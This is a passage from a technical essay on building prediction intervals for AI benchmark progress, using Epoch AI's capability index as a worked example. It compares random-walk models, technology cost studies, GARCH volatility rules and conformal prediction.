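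Measurement error is temporary in this sense, because if Epoch AI has overestimated GPT-5.5 Pro's score, the next model's score will probably not share the whole error. Yet the random walk carries the whole error into every forecast, and similar errors in earlier scores also make K̂ too large. In the July table, GPT-5.5 Pro's confidence interval runs from 158.4 to 170.3, though much of that uncertainty is probably common to all recent models. The state-space model of the previous section avoids the problem by separating measurement errors from lasting shocks.

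Seven points are too few to show which assumption is better. If scores scattered independently around a line, a small gain would tend to follow an unusually large one, and the correlation between successive changes would be −0.5, compared with zero in a random walk. The estimate for the ECI series is 0.02, which favours the random walk, but its standard error is about 0.4 because there are only six changes.

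The choice of sampling dates also matters, though less. Using the best scores at the end of each June and December instead lowers K̂ from 4.75 to 4.1 and the random walk's half-width four steps ahead from 24.7 to 21.4 points. (This takes the score of o3-pro, the leader in June 2025, from an earlier Epoch AI table.)

### Testing the random walk on 53 technologies

When one series is too short to test a forecasting method, a forecaster can test the method on many series. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this with the costs of technologies. They collected 66 yearly series, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 in which costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The technologies include transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, milk and many chemicals. Many of the series have only 15 or 20 points. They applied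 the random walk to the logarithm of the cost, so the drift is a steady percentage decline.

For each technology, they took every year that had at least five earlier changes, estimated the drift and volatility from the latest five changes alone, and forecast each later year for which they had data. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The same rule yields exactly one forecast for the ECI series. That forecast, made in October 2025 for April 2026, would have been 155.4 ± 10.7, an interval that contains the actual value of 161.3.

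Raw errors from such different forecasts aren't comparable. Under the formula, a 20-year forecast for transistors should typically miss by about a hundred times as much, in logs, as a one-year forecast for milk. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by K̂√(τ + τ²/m). If the random walk is correct, the rescaled errors collapse onto a single Student t distribution, meaning that they all follow it whatever the technology and forecast horizon. Forecasters can then use the errors from all the technologies to check the intervals for any one of them.

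The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so intervals from the plain random walk needed to be about 1.4 times as wide.

### Correlated changes

Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to correlation between successive changes. They extended the random walk so that part of each shock carries over into the next year:

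y_t − y_{t−1} = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1},

where the shocks v_t are independent and θ is the share that carries over. With θ = 0.63 the model matched the size of the errors well at nearly all forecast horizons from 1 to 20 years, and the rescaled errors fitted the predicted distribution.

The correlation between successive changes is θ/(1 + θ²), or 0.45, not θ itself. This value of θ doubles the squared errors because a shock v raises the series by v in the first year and by another 0.63v in the second. The total, 1.63v, has 2.66 times the variance of v, while the variance of a single year's change is only 1 + 0.63² = 1.40 times that of v. A forecaster who estimates volatility from yearly changes and assumes they are independent will therefore understate the long-run variance by a factor of 2.66/1.40, or 1.9.

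The correction matters most in the tails. Using 33 yearly changes in solar module prices, with an average decline of 10% a year and a volatility of 15%, the paper estimates a chance of about 5% that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Setting θ = 0 lowers the estimate to about 1%.

The figure of 0.63 was chosen to match the same forecast errors it was later tested on, which makes its success in the test less impressive and is a reason not to take it too literally. The test used 10,000 simulated data sets like the real one. With θ = 0.63, the simulated errors deviated from the predicted distribution by more than the real ones did in 16 to 21% of the data sets, depending on the measure, so the model passed. With θ = 0.25 the share was about 1% or less, and θ = 0 did worse still.

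Estimates from the individual series point to a lower value. Eight of the 53 estimates were at or near the limits of −1 and 1, a sign that the series was too short or that the model didn't fit. The other 45 averaged 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.35. The authors doubted that all technologies share one θ, but they used a single value because the separate estimates were so noisy that they would have made the forecasts worse. A forecaster with a short AI series also has to choose between a shared value and a noisy separate estimate for every quantity that sets the width of an interval.

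Some of the correlation may come from the way the data were recorded. Many of the costs are averages over a year, and as Farmer and Lafond point out, averaging makes successive changes correlated even in a pure random walk. The resulting correlation is about 0.25, equivalent to a θ of 0.27, which is also the average of the individual estimates. The half-yearly ECI series records the best score on a given date, so averaging adds no correlation to it. Applying θ = 0.63 to it anyway would raise the half-width four steps ahead from 24.7 to about 31 points, though the formula is inaccurate with so few changes.

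### Speed, volatility and the length of the record

Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile. In Farmer and Lafond's linear fit, yearly volatility equals 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logs, with an R² of 0.87. The rate and the volatility are both 0.02 for milk, 0.45 and 0.38 for DRAM memory chips, and 0.84 and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. A fit on log scales, in which the few fastest technologies have less influence, has an R² of 0.73. Farmer and Lafond had no firm explanation, but suggested that investors in technology may trade risk against return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

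The ratio of volatility to drift has no units, so we can compare the ECI with other technologies even though the index's scale is arbitrary. Converted to yearly steps, the ECI's drift is 11.8 points and its volatility is 6.7, a ratio of 0.57. The ratio is 0.55 for hard disks and 0.48 for transistors, so by this measure the ECI resembles computer hardware. The comparison is loose because the ECI's volatility is estimated very imprecisely, from only six changes. A 90% confidence interval for the half-yearly volatility K runs from 3.2 to 9.9 points.

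The relation between rate and volatility holds across technologies, each with one average rate and one average volatility, so it can't show whether a technology becomes more volatile when its own progress accelerates. If AI progress does, forecasters should expect larger surprises when it speeds up and widen their intervals.

The length of the estimation window affects how much the interval adapts to volatility. If a forecaster uses only the last five annual changes, the interval follows recent volatility to some extent, because one turbulent year makes up a fifth of the sample. A longer window makes the interval less responsive but gives more precise estimates of the drift and the volatility. When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the window from 4 changes to 16, the forecast errors, measured in units of K̂, became steadily smaller.

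The improvement was roughly the size expected if drift and volatility never changed. For example, under the plain random walk, the mean squared error ten years ahead should fall from 31.5 to 18.8, in units of K̂², when the window grows from eight changes to sixteen. If either drift or volatility had changed a great deal, old data would eventually have made the forecasts worse. This is some evidence for estimating one volatility from the whole record, but it isn't a test of whether the variance changes, and fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for windows longer than 16 changes.

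### Adding production to the forecast

A forecaster might try to narrow the interval by predicting progress from something that drives it instead of from time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested this with cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. An experience curve, also known as Wright's law, assumes that a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The paper used 51 of the 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

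Their model sets each year's change in log cost equal to ω times the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock with standard deviation σ. Writing X for the yearly change in log cumulative production, the expected squared error after τ years is

σ²(τ + (sum of the τ future X)²/(sum of the m past X²)).

If production grows steadily, every X has the same value r. The fraction then becomes (τr)²/(mr²) = τ²/m, and the formula reduces to the one for the random walk with drift.

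Lafond and colleagues again made forecasts from five past changes. They gave the experience curve the actual future production, which no real forecaster would know, and it still did only slightly better than the plain time trend. The two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

The reason is that cumulative production is very smooth. If yearly production grows by 10% a year on average, with a volatility of 10%, the paper's approximation implies a volatility of only about 2.2% for the growth of cumulative production, which makes it hard to distinguish from a steady time trend. Forecasting the ECI from training compute would probably have the same problem for as long as compute grows steadily. Production, or compute, becomes useful when its growth is about to change, because a time trend can't account for that.

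The follow-up's estimate of the shared correlation is uncertain. It uses 0.19, the average of the individual estimates after removing nine extreme ones. Matching the distribution of forecast errors instead suggests about 0.4, but that value changes with the window length and the maximum forecast horizon. The follow-up treats this as a sign that the model is not quite right or that the process changes over time. Raising the correlation from 0.19 to 0.63 widens the interval by about 18% in long forecasts. Replacing the regression with a random walk widens it by 80% for the ECI two years ahead, so whether shocks last matters much more than the exact correlation.

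### Why costs may be a poor guide to AI scores

These results support the random walk's rule for how errors grow, but only for the kind of series tested. Both studies used data that earlier researchers had published, and Lafond and colleagues warn that such a collection probably has a strong sample bias. Farmer and Lafond also chose their technologies by looking at the whole record, including the years that they then forecast. They removed 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Someone forecasting in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. The growth of the errors looked the same when Farmer and Lafond used a random half of the remaining 53 technologies, but that check can't correct for how the 53 were chosen.

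Costs also have more stable units than ECI scores, because past scores change when Epoch AI re-estimates the index. Between an earlier Epoch AI table and the July one, GPT-5.2 rose from 152.0 to 153.8 and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 152.9 to 150.7. Of the seven scores in the worked example, those in both tables moved by less than half a point, so revisions have hardly affected these intervals. Revisions could matter more for the newest models, which have had fewer tests. The cost data have a related weakness, because a television from 1970 and one from 1990 are not the same product.

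A record score can never fall, unlike costs, which can rise from one year to the next. But a random walk with normally distributed shocks and the ECI's drift and volatility would produce declines in about 11% of half-year periods. The true distribution of changes must be lopsided, with many small gains and a few large ones, so a symmetric interval probably has the wrong shape at short forecast horizons.

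A more serious doubt is whether the drift is stable. The finding that longer windows forecast better depends on the drift changing little, but Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In the half-yearly series, the first two changes average 0.9 points and the last four average 8.4. Leaving out the first two raises the random walk's central forecast for April 2028 from 185 to 195, although it is hard to establish a change in slope with so few data points.

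AI progress may also be faster than anything in the cost data. Kwa and colleagues estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 207 days, which is growth of 1.22 a year in natural logs. The rate for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 technologies, is 0.84. The fitted relation between speed and volatility would imply a yearly volatility of about 0.95 for time horizons. A 90% interval one year ahead would extend a factor of 4.8 in either direction, even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. Nobody knows whether the relation holds at that speed, or for a measure of performance rather than cost.

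Pooling several AI series would avoid the comparison with chemicals and milk, but the ECI, METR's time horizons and individual benchmarks mostly measure the same models from the same few companies. When a model such as o1 does unexpectedly well, it does so on many benchmarks at once, so ten AI series provide far fewer than ten independent tests of an interval.

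## Volatility models: widths that follow the size of recent errors

The random walk uses one volatility for the whole series, while volatility models estimate one for each date and give recent errors the most weight. The next interval therefore widens after a run of large errors and narrows after a run of small ones. Economists apply these models mainly to financial markets, where large price changes tend to follow other large ones and thousands of daily prices are available for fitting.

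### Three rules for updating the width

Let e_t be the error of the forecast for date t, and s_t² the variance the forecaster assigned to it in advance. If errors are normally distributed, a 90% interval extends 1.645 × s_t on either side of the forecast. Each rule below calculates the next variance from errors already observed.

A rolling standard deviation uses the last m errors and weights them equally:

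s_{t+1}² = (e_t² + e_{t−1}² + … + e_{t−m+1}²)/m.

Farmer and Lafond used a rule of this kind when they estimated each technology's volatility from its latest five changes.

An exponentially weighted standard deviation mixes the last variance with the last squared error:

s_{t+1}² = λs_t² + (1 − λ)e_t²,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. The weight of an old error shrinks by the factor λ at each step but never quite reaches zero.

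GARCH, short for generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, adds a constant:

s_{t+1}² = ω + a e_t² + b s_t².

This is GARCH(1,1), which uses one past squared error and one past variance. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, extended Robert Engle's 1982 ARCH model, in which the variance depends only on past squared errors. If a + b is below 1, the constant ω pulls the variance back towards a long-run level, V = ω/(1 − a − b). Exponential weighting is the special case with ω = 0, a = 1 − λ and b = λ, and it has no long-run level.

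To compare the rules, suppose that errors have been 2 points in size for a long time. All three rules then give a variance of 4 and a 90% interval of ±3.3 points. Now a record misses its forecast by 6 points. With a rolling window of eight errors, λ = 0.8, a = 0.2, b = 0.7 and ω = 0.4 (so that V is 4), the next variance is

- (36 + 7 × 4)/8 = 8 for the rolling window,
- 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 36 = 10.4 for exponential weighting,
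- 0.4 + 0.2 × 36 + 0.7 × 4 = 10.4 for GARCH.

If every later error is 2 points again, the half-widths of the 90% intervals develop as follows.

| Forecast after the large error | Rolling | Exponential | GARCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2nd | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| 4th | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 8th | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 9th | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

The rolling interval stays wide for eight forecasts, then shrinks suddenly when the large error leaves the window, even though nothing unusual has happened on that date. The other two narrow gradually. A constant-width interval calculated from fifty errors, including the large one, would widen only from ±3.3 to ±3.5 points.

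The 6-point error itself falls well outside the interval under every rule, so the rules help only if more large errors follow. If all later errors are also 6 points, the exponential interval approaches ±9.9 points, which is right for errors with a standard deviation of 6. The GARCH interval levels off at ±8.3, because ω keeps pulling the variance towards its old level until the forecaster re-estimates the coefficients.

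All three rules use squared errors, so when a model scores far above the forecast, the next interval extends further down as well as further up. The GJR-GARCH and EGARCH variants let upward and downward surprises of the same size have different effects on the variance, but the interval still widens on both sides.

Stochastic volatility models treat the variance as a hidden quantity with its own random shocks. Hwang and Valls Pereira (2004), in *Small Sample Properties of GARCH Estimates and Persistence*, write such a model as log(e_t²) = μ + x_t + ε_t, where the hidden log variance x_t follows x_t = φx_{t−1} + η_t. Past errors and the coefficients determine the variance completely in GARCH, but in a stochastic volatility model a large error may come from a turbulent period or from an unlucky draw in a calm one. The forecaster has to weigh the two possibilities, as with a surprising score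 in the state-space model. The noise ε_t makes this difficult. If errors are normal, ε_t has a standard deviation of 2.2, which corresponds to a factor of about nine in the variance, so a forecaster needs many errors to follow x_t.

### How the adjustment fades with the forecast horizon

The table above describes a series of forecasts, each one step ahead. A forecaster looking several steps ahead has to say today how volatile those later steps will be. In GARCH, the squared error at any step is expected to equal its variance, so if one step's variance is s², the expected variance of the next is ω + (a + b)s². The distance from the long-run level V therefore shrinks by the factor a + b at each step. If s₁² is the variance forecast for the first step, the forecast for step k is

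V + (a + b)^(k−1) × (s₁² − V).

With a + b = 0.9, about 43% (0.9⁸) of the excess variance remains at the ninth step. In the example, the excess falls from 6.4 to 2.8 and the half-width from 5.3 to 4.3 points. The half-width falls more slowly than in the table because the forecaster doesn't know that the later errors will be small.

The effect on a long-range interval also depends on whether shocks last. If errors are temporary, only the variance at the target date matters. In a random walk, the interval must cover the sum of all the shocks up to that date, including those from the high-variance first steps. The next table uses the same GARCH example with one-month steps and shows how much wider than normal each interval would be. It leaves out uncertainty in the slope or drift; including it would make the percentages smaller still.

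| Forecast horizon | Excess variance remaining in that month | Extra width, temporary errors | Extra width, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | 61% | 61% |
| 1 year | 31% | 23% | 40% |
| 2 years | 9% | 7% | 27% |
| 3 years | 3% | 2% | 20% |

Multiplying the latest volatility by the square root of the number of steps would give an interval 61% wider than normal at every forecast horizon. That is correct for one month, but in a random walk it is about 15% too wide at one year and about a third too wide at three years. Christoffersen, Diebold and Schuermann (1998), in *Horizon Problems and Extreme Events in Financial Risk Management*, criticise banks that used this shortcut to turn one-day volatility into annual volatility. The scaled figures are correct on average but fluctuate far too much.

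How much of the adjustment remains after one to three years depends mostly on how long turbulent periods last. Christoffersen and colleagues give a = 0.10 and b = 0.85 as typical for daily financial returns. When an analyst sums daily returns into h-day returns, the persistence a + b becomes (a + b)^h. With these values, persistence is 0.95 from one day to the next but only about 0.01 from one 90-day period to the next. A series of quarterly returns would therefore show almost no changes in volatility, even though the daily series shows many.

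That calculation assumes that the GARCH model is correct, so Christoffersen and colleagues also ran a test that needs no volatility model. They took 6,327 daily values of the Dow Jones Composite stock index, from 1974 to 1998, and calculated returns over periods of 1 to 20 trading days. For each period length, they set a constant interval of plus or minus two standard deviations and recorded which returns fell inside it. If volatility is predictable from one period to the next, the returns that fall outside the interval come in clusters. They found clear clustering for periods of up to a week, mixed results at two to three weeks, and no clustering beyond that. *How Relevant is Volatility Forecasting for Financial Risk Management?*, by Christoffersen and Diebold, also found that predictability fades quickly.

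The test gets weaker as the periods get longer. There are only about 316 separate 20-day returns, and perhaps 15 of them would fall outside a two-standard-deviation interval, so we could easily miss mild clustering. We also can't infer from stock returns how long turbulence lasts in AI progress. If a new training method unsettled the field for years, persistence could be 0.9 from one half-year to the next, and 73% of the excess variance would remain at the fourth step, two years ahead. If persistence were 0.9 a month, it would be 0.53 per half-year, and 15% would remain.

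GARCH may also give recent errors too much weight when forecasting distant dates. Every multi-step forecast starts from the same s₁², so the weight on recent errors relative to older ones is the same in a three-year forecast as in a one-month forecast. *Time Series Volatility Forecasts for Option Valuation and Risk Management* lists this as a deficiency of GARCH-type models at long forecast horizons. Figlewski (1994), in *Forecasting Volatility Using Historical Data*, doubts that either a constant variance or constant GARCH coefficients will hold over long periods, which is a problem for both methods.

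### A test on bicycles, electricity, air pollution and a river

The best recent evidence for GARCH-based widths at short forecast horizons comes from Cho and Matteson's *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026). They started with Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, three models trained on many kinds of time series so that they can forecast a new series without being fitted to it. For daily bike rentals in the Washington area, the models' own 80% intervals cover about 80% of outcomes overall, but coverage drops below 60% in some periods because errors are much larger in summer, when demand peaks.

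Cho and Matteson's correction has three steps:

1. They divide each past error by the spread that the model reported for that forecast. An average result above 1 means that the model was overconfident.
2. They fit a GARCH model to these rescaled errors and use it to predict the scale of the next one.
3. They multiply the model's next reported spread by the predicted scale. If the model reports a spread of 700 rentals and GARCH predicts a scale of 1.3, the corrected spread is 910.

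The forecasts run from 1 to 16 days ahead, with a separate GARCH model for each horizon. Each model is a standard GARCH, GJR-GARCH or EGARCH with either normal or skewed, heavy-tailed errors, whichever combination gives the most accurate coverage on the latest fifth of the errors.

Cho and Matteson calculated the share of outcomes inside the intervals over every window of 100 consecutive forecasts. To get the local coverage error, they subtracted 80% from each share, squared the differences, averaged them and took the square root. This error would not normally reach zero, because even intervals that each had exactly an 80% chance of containing the outcome, independently of the others, would have an error of about √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 0.04.

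The following figures are for Chronos, 1 to 4 days ahead. The middle four columns are conformal methods, which don't model the variance.

| Data set | Uncorrected | Adaptive conformal inference | Quantile tracking | EnbPI | SPCI | GARCH correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| Colorado River flow | 0.089 | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.210 | 0.171 | 0.062 |
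| New York electricity demand | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.119 | 0.159 | 0.133 | 0.057 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 0.080 | 0.157 | 0.102 | 0.173 | 0.159 | 0.064 |

The GARCH correction had the lowest local coverage error in 34 of 36 combinations of three models, four data sets and three ranges of forecast horizon. On the bike rental data, its error was close to the 0.04 that chance alone would produce.

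According to the paper's text, SPCI is the best conformal method by this measure and quantile tracking is among the worst, but the results table contradicts this. In the table, quantile tracking was the best of the four conformal methods in 32 of the 36 cases, and SPCI was the best in the other four cases. The uncorrected intervals had a lower error than every conformal method in 35 of the 36 cases. One possible reason is that the GARCH correction keeps the variation in width from the forecasting model, while the conformal methods appear to recalculate the widths from the raw errors.

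The results also depend on tuning. Quantile tracking moves the width by a fixed step after each outcome. When Cho and Matteson doubled that step, quantile tracking beat the GARCH correction in 8 of 9 cases on the nitrogen dioxide data, but GARCH kept its lead on the other three data sets. They didn't compare GARCH with a rolling or exponentially weighted standard deviation, so their results don't show how much of the gain would come from any rule that follows recent squared errors.

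The better local coverage generally did not require much wider intervals. For Chronos forecasts 1 to 4 days ahead, the typical interval width grew from 1,947 to 2,059 bike rentals, but shrank from 1,056 to 938 cubic feet per second for the river. According to the text, the intervals tend to cover slightly too much. In the table, that is true of bike rentals, where average coverage was 82 to 85%, but on the other data sets it was 78 to 81%.

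Cho and Matteson also prove that if volatility jumps by enough and the first error after the jump is of typical size for the new volatility, the next GARCH interval will be closer to the right width than the next quantile-tracking interval. GARCH responds to the size of a miss, while quantile tracking responds only to whether there was one. The theorem covers just the first forecast after the jump, and even that GARCH interval can be far from the right width. In the earlier example, if volatility jumps from 2 to 10 points and the first error is 10, GARCH's next standard deviation is 4.8, less than half the correct value of 10.

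The authors name misspecification as the main limit of their method, since the intervals will be wrong if GARCH describes the changes in volatility badly or if the errors don't follow the assumed distribution. The choice of distribution matters most for intervals with high coverage, because they depend on rare, large errors. On the river data, the method's 95% intervals covered only 88 to 92% of outcomes.

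They also report that the correction weakens beyond 4 to 8 steps, as the GARCH forecast returns to its long-run level. For bike rentals with Chronos, the correction lowered the local coverage error by 35% at 1 to 4 days ahead but by only 12% at 9 to 16 days. For nitrogen dioxide at 9 to 16 days, the intervals from Chronos and Moirai had slightly lower errors without the correction.

### Fitting a volatility model to a short series

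The paper's calibration window holds 256 past errors at each forecast horizon, according to an appendix, and each data set provided about 3,000 starting dates for forecasts. The half-yearly ECI series has six changes. At two a year, it would take 128 years to collect 256, and 50 years to fill a single window of 100 forecasts for checking local coverage. All four data sets also have pronounced changes in volatility, which GARCH can model, but a forecaster with a short AI series doesn't know whether that series has them.

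Even 256 errors are few for GARCH. Hwang and Valls Pereira simulated 1,000 series with known coefficients for each case, and they recommend at least 250 observations for ARCH(1) and 500 for GARCH(1,1). When the true values were a = 0.1 and b = 0.6 and each series had 100 observations, 83.1% of the fits failed under the usual requirement that neither coefficient be negative. More fits succeeded under looser requirements, but their estimates of b were much too low.

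The same thing happened with real data. Hwang and Valls Pereira estimated b at 0.914 from 2,000 daily returns of the S&P 500. When they split the returns into shorter stretches, the estimates averaged 0.459 for 250 days and 0.01 for 100 days. Someone with only 100 observations could conclude that turbulence ends almost at once when it lasts for months. Cho and Matteson's results suggest that a rough fit can still improve intervals, but their windows were more than 40 times as long as the ECI series.

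A rolling standard deviation has no coefficients to fit, yet it also needs data. If n changes are independent and normal with a constant standard deviation σ, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from

s × √((n − 1)/q_high) to s × √((n − 1)/q_low),

where s is the estimate and q_low and q_high are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Number of changes | 95% confidence interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate |
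|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 12 | 0.7 to 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.8 to 1.3 |
| 256 | 0.92 to 1.10 |

The last three changes in the ECI series have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. From these changes alone, a forecaster could conclude only that the volatility is probably between 2 and 26 points per half-year.

Accounting for this uncertainty makes intervals wider. With three changes, a 90% interval that ignores it and uses the normal multiplier of 1.645 covers only about 76% of outcomes, even if the forecaster knows the drift. The correct multiplier, from the Student t distribution, is 2.92 with three changes and 2.015 with six. If volatility is constant, using the last three changes instead of all six makes intervals 35% wider on average and much more variable from one forecast to the next, without improving coverage.

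Exponential weighting has the same drawback, though it is less visible. With λ = 0.8, the variance estimate is about as noisy as one from nine equally weighted errors, because the effective number of errors is (1 + λ)/(1 − λ). Even if volatility never changed, the width would typically be wrong by about a quarter. A larger λ reduces the noise, but it slows the response and gives more weight to the starting value, which the forecaster has to choose. After six changes, the starting value still accounts for 26% of the variance estimate with λ = 0.8 and 53% with λ = 0.9.

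## Conformal prediction with fixed and scaled widths

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from ranked past errors. It requires no volatility coefficients or assumed error distribution, but the errors must be exchangeable, which is hard to achieve when the series has a trend.

### Ranking past errors

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, describe it in steps like these:

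1. Divide the past cases at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the forecasting model to the training set only.
3. Predict the n calibration cases with this model and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed share of misses and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Call this error Q. The interval for a new case is the forecast ± Q.

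With 19 calibration errors and a 90% target, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the half-width is the second-largest error.

The calibration cases have to be separate because errors on the training cases are too small, and intervals based on them can cover far fewer outcomes than intended.

We can prove coverage by ranking the new case's error together with the n calibration errors. If all n + 1 errors are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The outcome falls inside the interval exactly when the new error is no larger than Q. Without ties, that means a rank of k or lower, which has probability k/(n + 1). This is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up, and ties can only raise the probability of coverage.

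The proof uses exchangeability only once, to show that the new error is equally likely to have any rank. It assumes nothing about the model's accuracy or the shape of the error distribution. A poor model produces large errors and therefore wide intervals. If no errors are tied, average coverage is also less than 1/(n + 1) above the target.

When there are only a few cases, holding some back leaves little data to fit the model. Full conformal prediction uses all of them. For each possible value of the new outcome, the forecaster adds that value to the data, refits the model, and keeps the value if its error is among the k smallest. *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists* (Paul and Schaffer, 2024) gives an example with ten numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The model is the average, and the target coverage is 50%, so k is 6. Trying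 whole numbers gives an interval from 93 to 105, close to the central half of the distribution, 93.3 to 106.7. Full conformal prediction requires a model that treats all data points alike, which rules out a random walk forecast because that forecast starts from the latest value.

### Scaled errors and quantile regression

In split conformal prediction, Q is the same for every new case, so the interval has constant width. Lei and colleagues simulated 1,000 points whose noise grew steadily from zero at one end of the range to a standard deviation of about 1 at the other. A constant-width 90% interval covered 89.7% of new points overall, but too many where the noise was small and too few where it was large.

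To fix this, they divide each calibration error by s(x), the predicted scale for a case with inputs x. They then take Q from the ranked ratios, and the interval for a new case is the forecast ± Q × s(x). In the simulation, this reduced the average width from 1.247 to 1.105 and brought coverage close to 90% throughout the range.

The scale can come from any of the methods in the previous sections. For a random walk it could be √(τ + τ²/m), which makes the interval grow with the forecast horizon. It could also be a GARCH forecast of volatility, which makes the interval adaptive. Q replaces the multiplier from the normal or Student t distribution. If large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, more of the ratios will be large, which makes Q larger.

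Lei and colleagues point out that if the noise is constant, scaled intervals are generally wider on average than constant ones, because estimating the scale adds randomness. The increase was small in their simulation, but it would be larger with less data. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, point out that the forecaster usually estimates the scale from training errors, which are too small. A flexible model may fit its training cases almost perfectly, and its training errors are then of little use for predicting where it will do badly.

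Romano and colleagues predict the ends of the interval directly, so they don't need a separate scale. They use quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen share of outcomes should fall below. For the 95% curve, the loss is 0.95 for each point an outcome lies above the curve and 0.05 for each point it lies below, so the curve that minimizes the total loss leaves about 5% of outcomes above it. A 5% curve and a 95% curve together form a 90% interval whose width can change from case to case.

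These fitted curves have no coverage guarantee, so the forecaster corrects them with a calibration set. If the curves for a case are lo and hi and the outcome is y, its score is

E = max(lo − y, y − hi).

The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. The forecaster ranks the scores, takes Q at the same rank k as before, and uses the interval from lo − Q to hi + Q. If the curves for some date are at 150 and 160 and Q is 1.5, the interval runs from 148.5 to 161.5. If the curves were too far apart, Q is negative and the interval is narrower than the gap between them.

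Romano and colleagues compared the methods on eleven data sets, including bike rentals, medical spending and the strength of concrete. They divided outcomes by their average size, so a width of 2 is twice that average. The table gives the average width of nominal 90% intervals.

| Method | With random forests | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant width | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Scaled errors | 1.82 | 1.81 |
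| Conformalized quantile regression | 1.41 | 1.40 |
| Quantile regression without the correction | 2.23 | 1.49 |

The three conformal methods all covered about 90% of outcomes. Without the correction, coverage was 92.6% with random forests and 88.5% with neural networks.

These reductions are large, but they come from differences between cases, such as between patients. The authors split each data set at random, which made the training, calibration and test cases exchangeable. Their results therefore support varying the width when known inputs predict the size of the error. In AI forecasting, such inputs might be the forecast horizon or the measurement error of a model's score. Random splits can't show whether recent errors predict the size of the next one.

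Quantile regression also needs many cases. Each of the seven half-yearly ECI scores is 14% of the data, so a 95% line fitted to them would touch the highest points and have no score above it.

Both methods guarantee only marginal coverage, which is an average over all cases, so coverage can be too low in turbulent periods. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee the stated coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the data, because a kind of case may be so rare that the data contain no example of it. Past errors then can't rule out much larger errors in such cases. Scaled errors and quantile regression often improve local coverage, but only to the extent that the estimated scale or curves are accurate.

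### How many errors an interval needs

If the rank k is larger than the number of calibration errors, the only interval with guaranteed coverage is infinitely wide. A finite interval therefore needs at least (1 − α)/α errors, which is 4 for an 80% interval, 9 for a 90% interval and 19 for a 95% interval. With n errors, the highest coverage level a finite interval can guarantee is n/(n + 1).

Romano and colleagues also describe a version that controls misses above and below the interval separately. This suits AI records, which can jump up but never fall. However, a 90% interval can then miss on each side at most 5% of the time, so calibrating it takes at least 19 past forecast errors instead of 9.

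The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets that a forecaster might have drawn, but the forecaster has only one. If its errors happen to be small, every interval based on them will be too narrow, even if there are enough errors for a finite interval. For independent errors without ties, coverage varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 20 errors and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 6 percentage points.

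| Calibration errors | Error used as half-width | Average coverage | Middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Largest | 85.7% | 61 to 99% |
| 9 | Largest | 90.0% | 72 to 99% |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 90.5% | 78 to 98% |
| 100 | 91st smallest | 90.1% | 85 to 94% |
| 1,000 | 901st smallest | 90.0% | 88 to 92% |

The half-yearly ECI series has six changes. If the forecast is the latest score, no parameters need fitting, so all six changes can serve as calibration errors, which allows a coverage level of at most 85.7%. The largest change was 10.8 points and the latest score is 161.3. Since a record can't fall, the interval for October 2026 runs from 161.3 to 172.1. At the same level, the random walk with drift gives 158.3 to 176.1. Its upper end is higher because the normal distribution allows for changes larger than any in the data, while the conformal interval stops at the largest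 change so far.

This interval's guaranteed coverage depends on the assumption that the next change is exchangeable with the previous six. The two smallest changes came first, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. This would happen with a probability of 1 in 15 if the order were random, but a pattern noticed after looking at the data is weak evidence. If only the last four changes are exchangeable with the next one, the interval stays the same, but its guaranteed coverage falls to 80%.

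### Calibrating a forecast of a trend

Raw scores in a rising series aren't exchangeable, because the newest is nearly always the highest. Subtracting a trend may not solve this, since successive errors may still be related. Diaz-Martinez, Wang and Moraga warn in *Conformal Prediction Tools in R* (2026) that standard conformal intervals for time series can systematically cover too few outcomes.

To use conformal prediction, the forecaster has to find a quantity that is at least roughly exchangeable. In a random walk with independent shocks, the changes are exchangeable. If scores scatter independently around a fixed line, the deviations from the line are exchangeable but the changes aren't. The forecaster therefore still has to decide whether shocks last. If the drift or the volatility changes over time, neither quantity is exchangeable.

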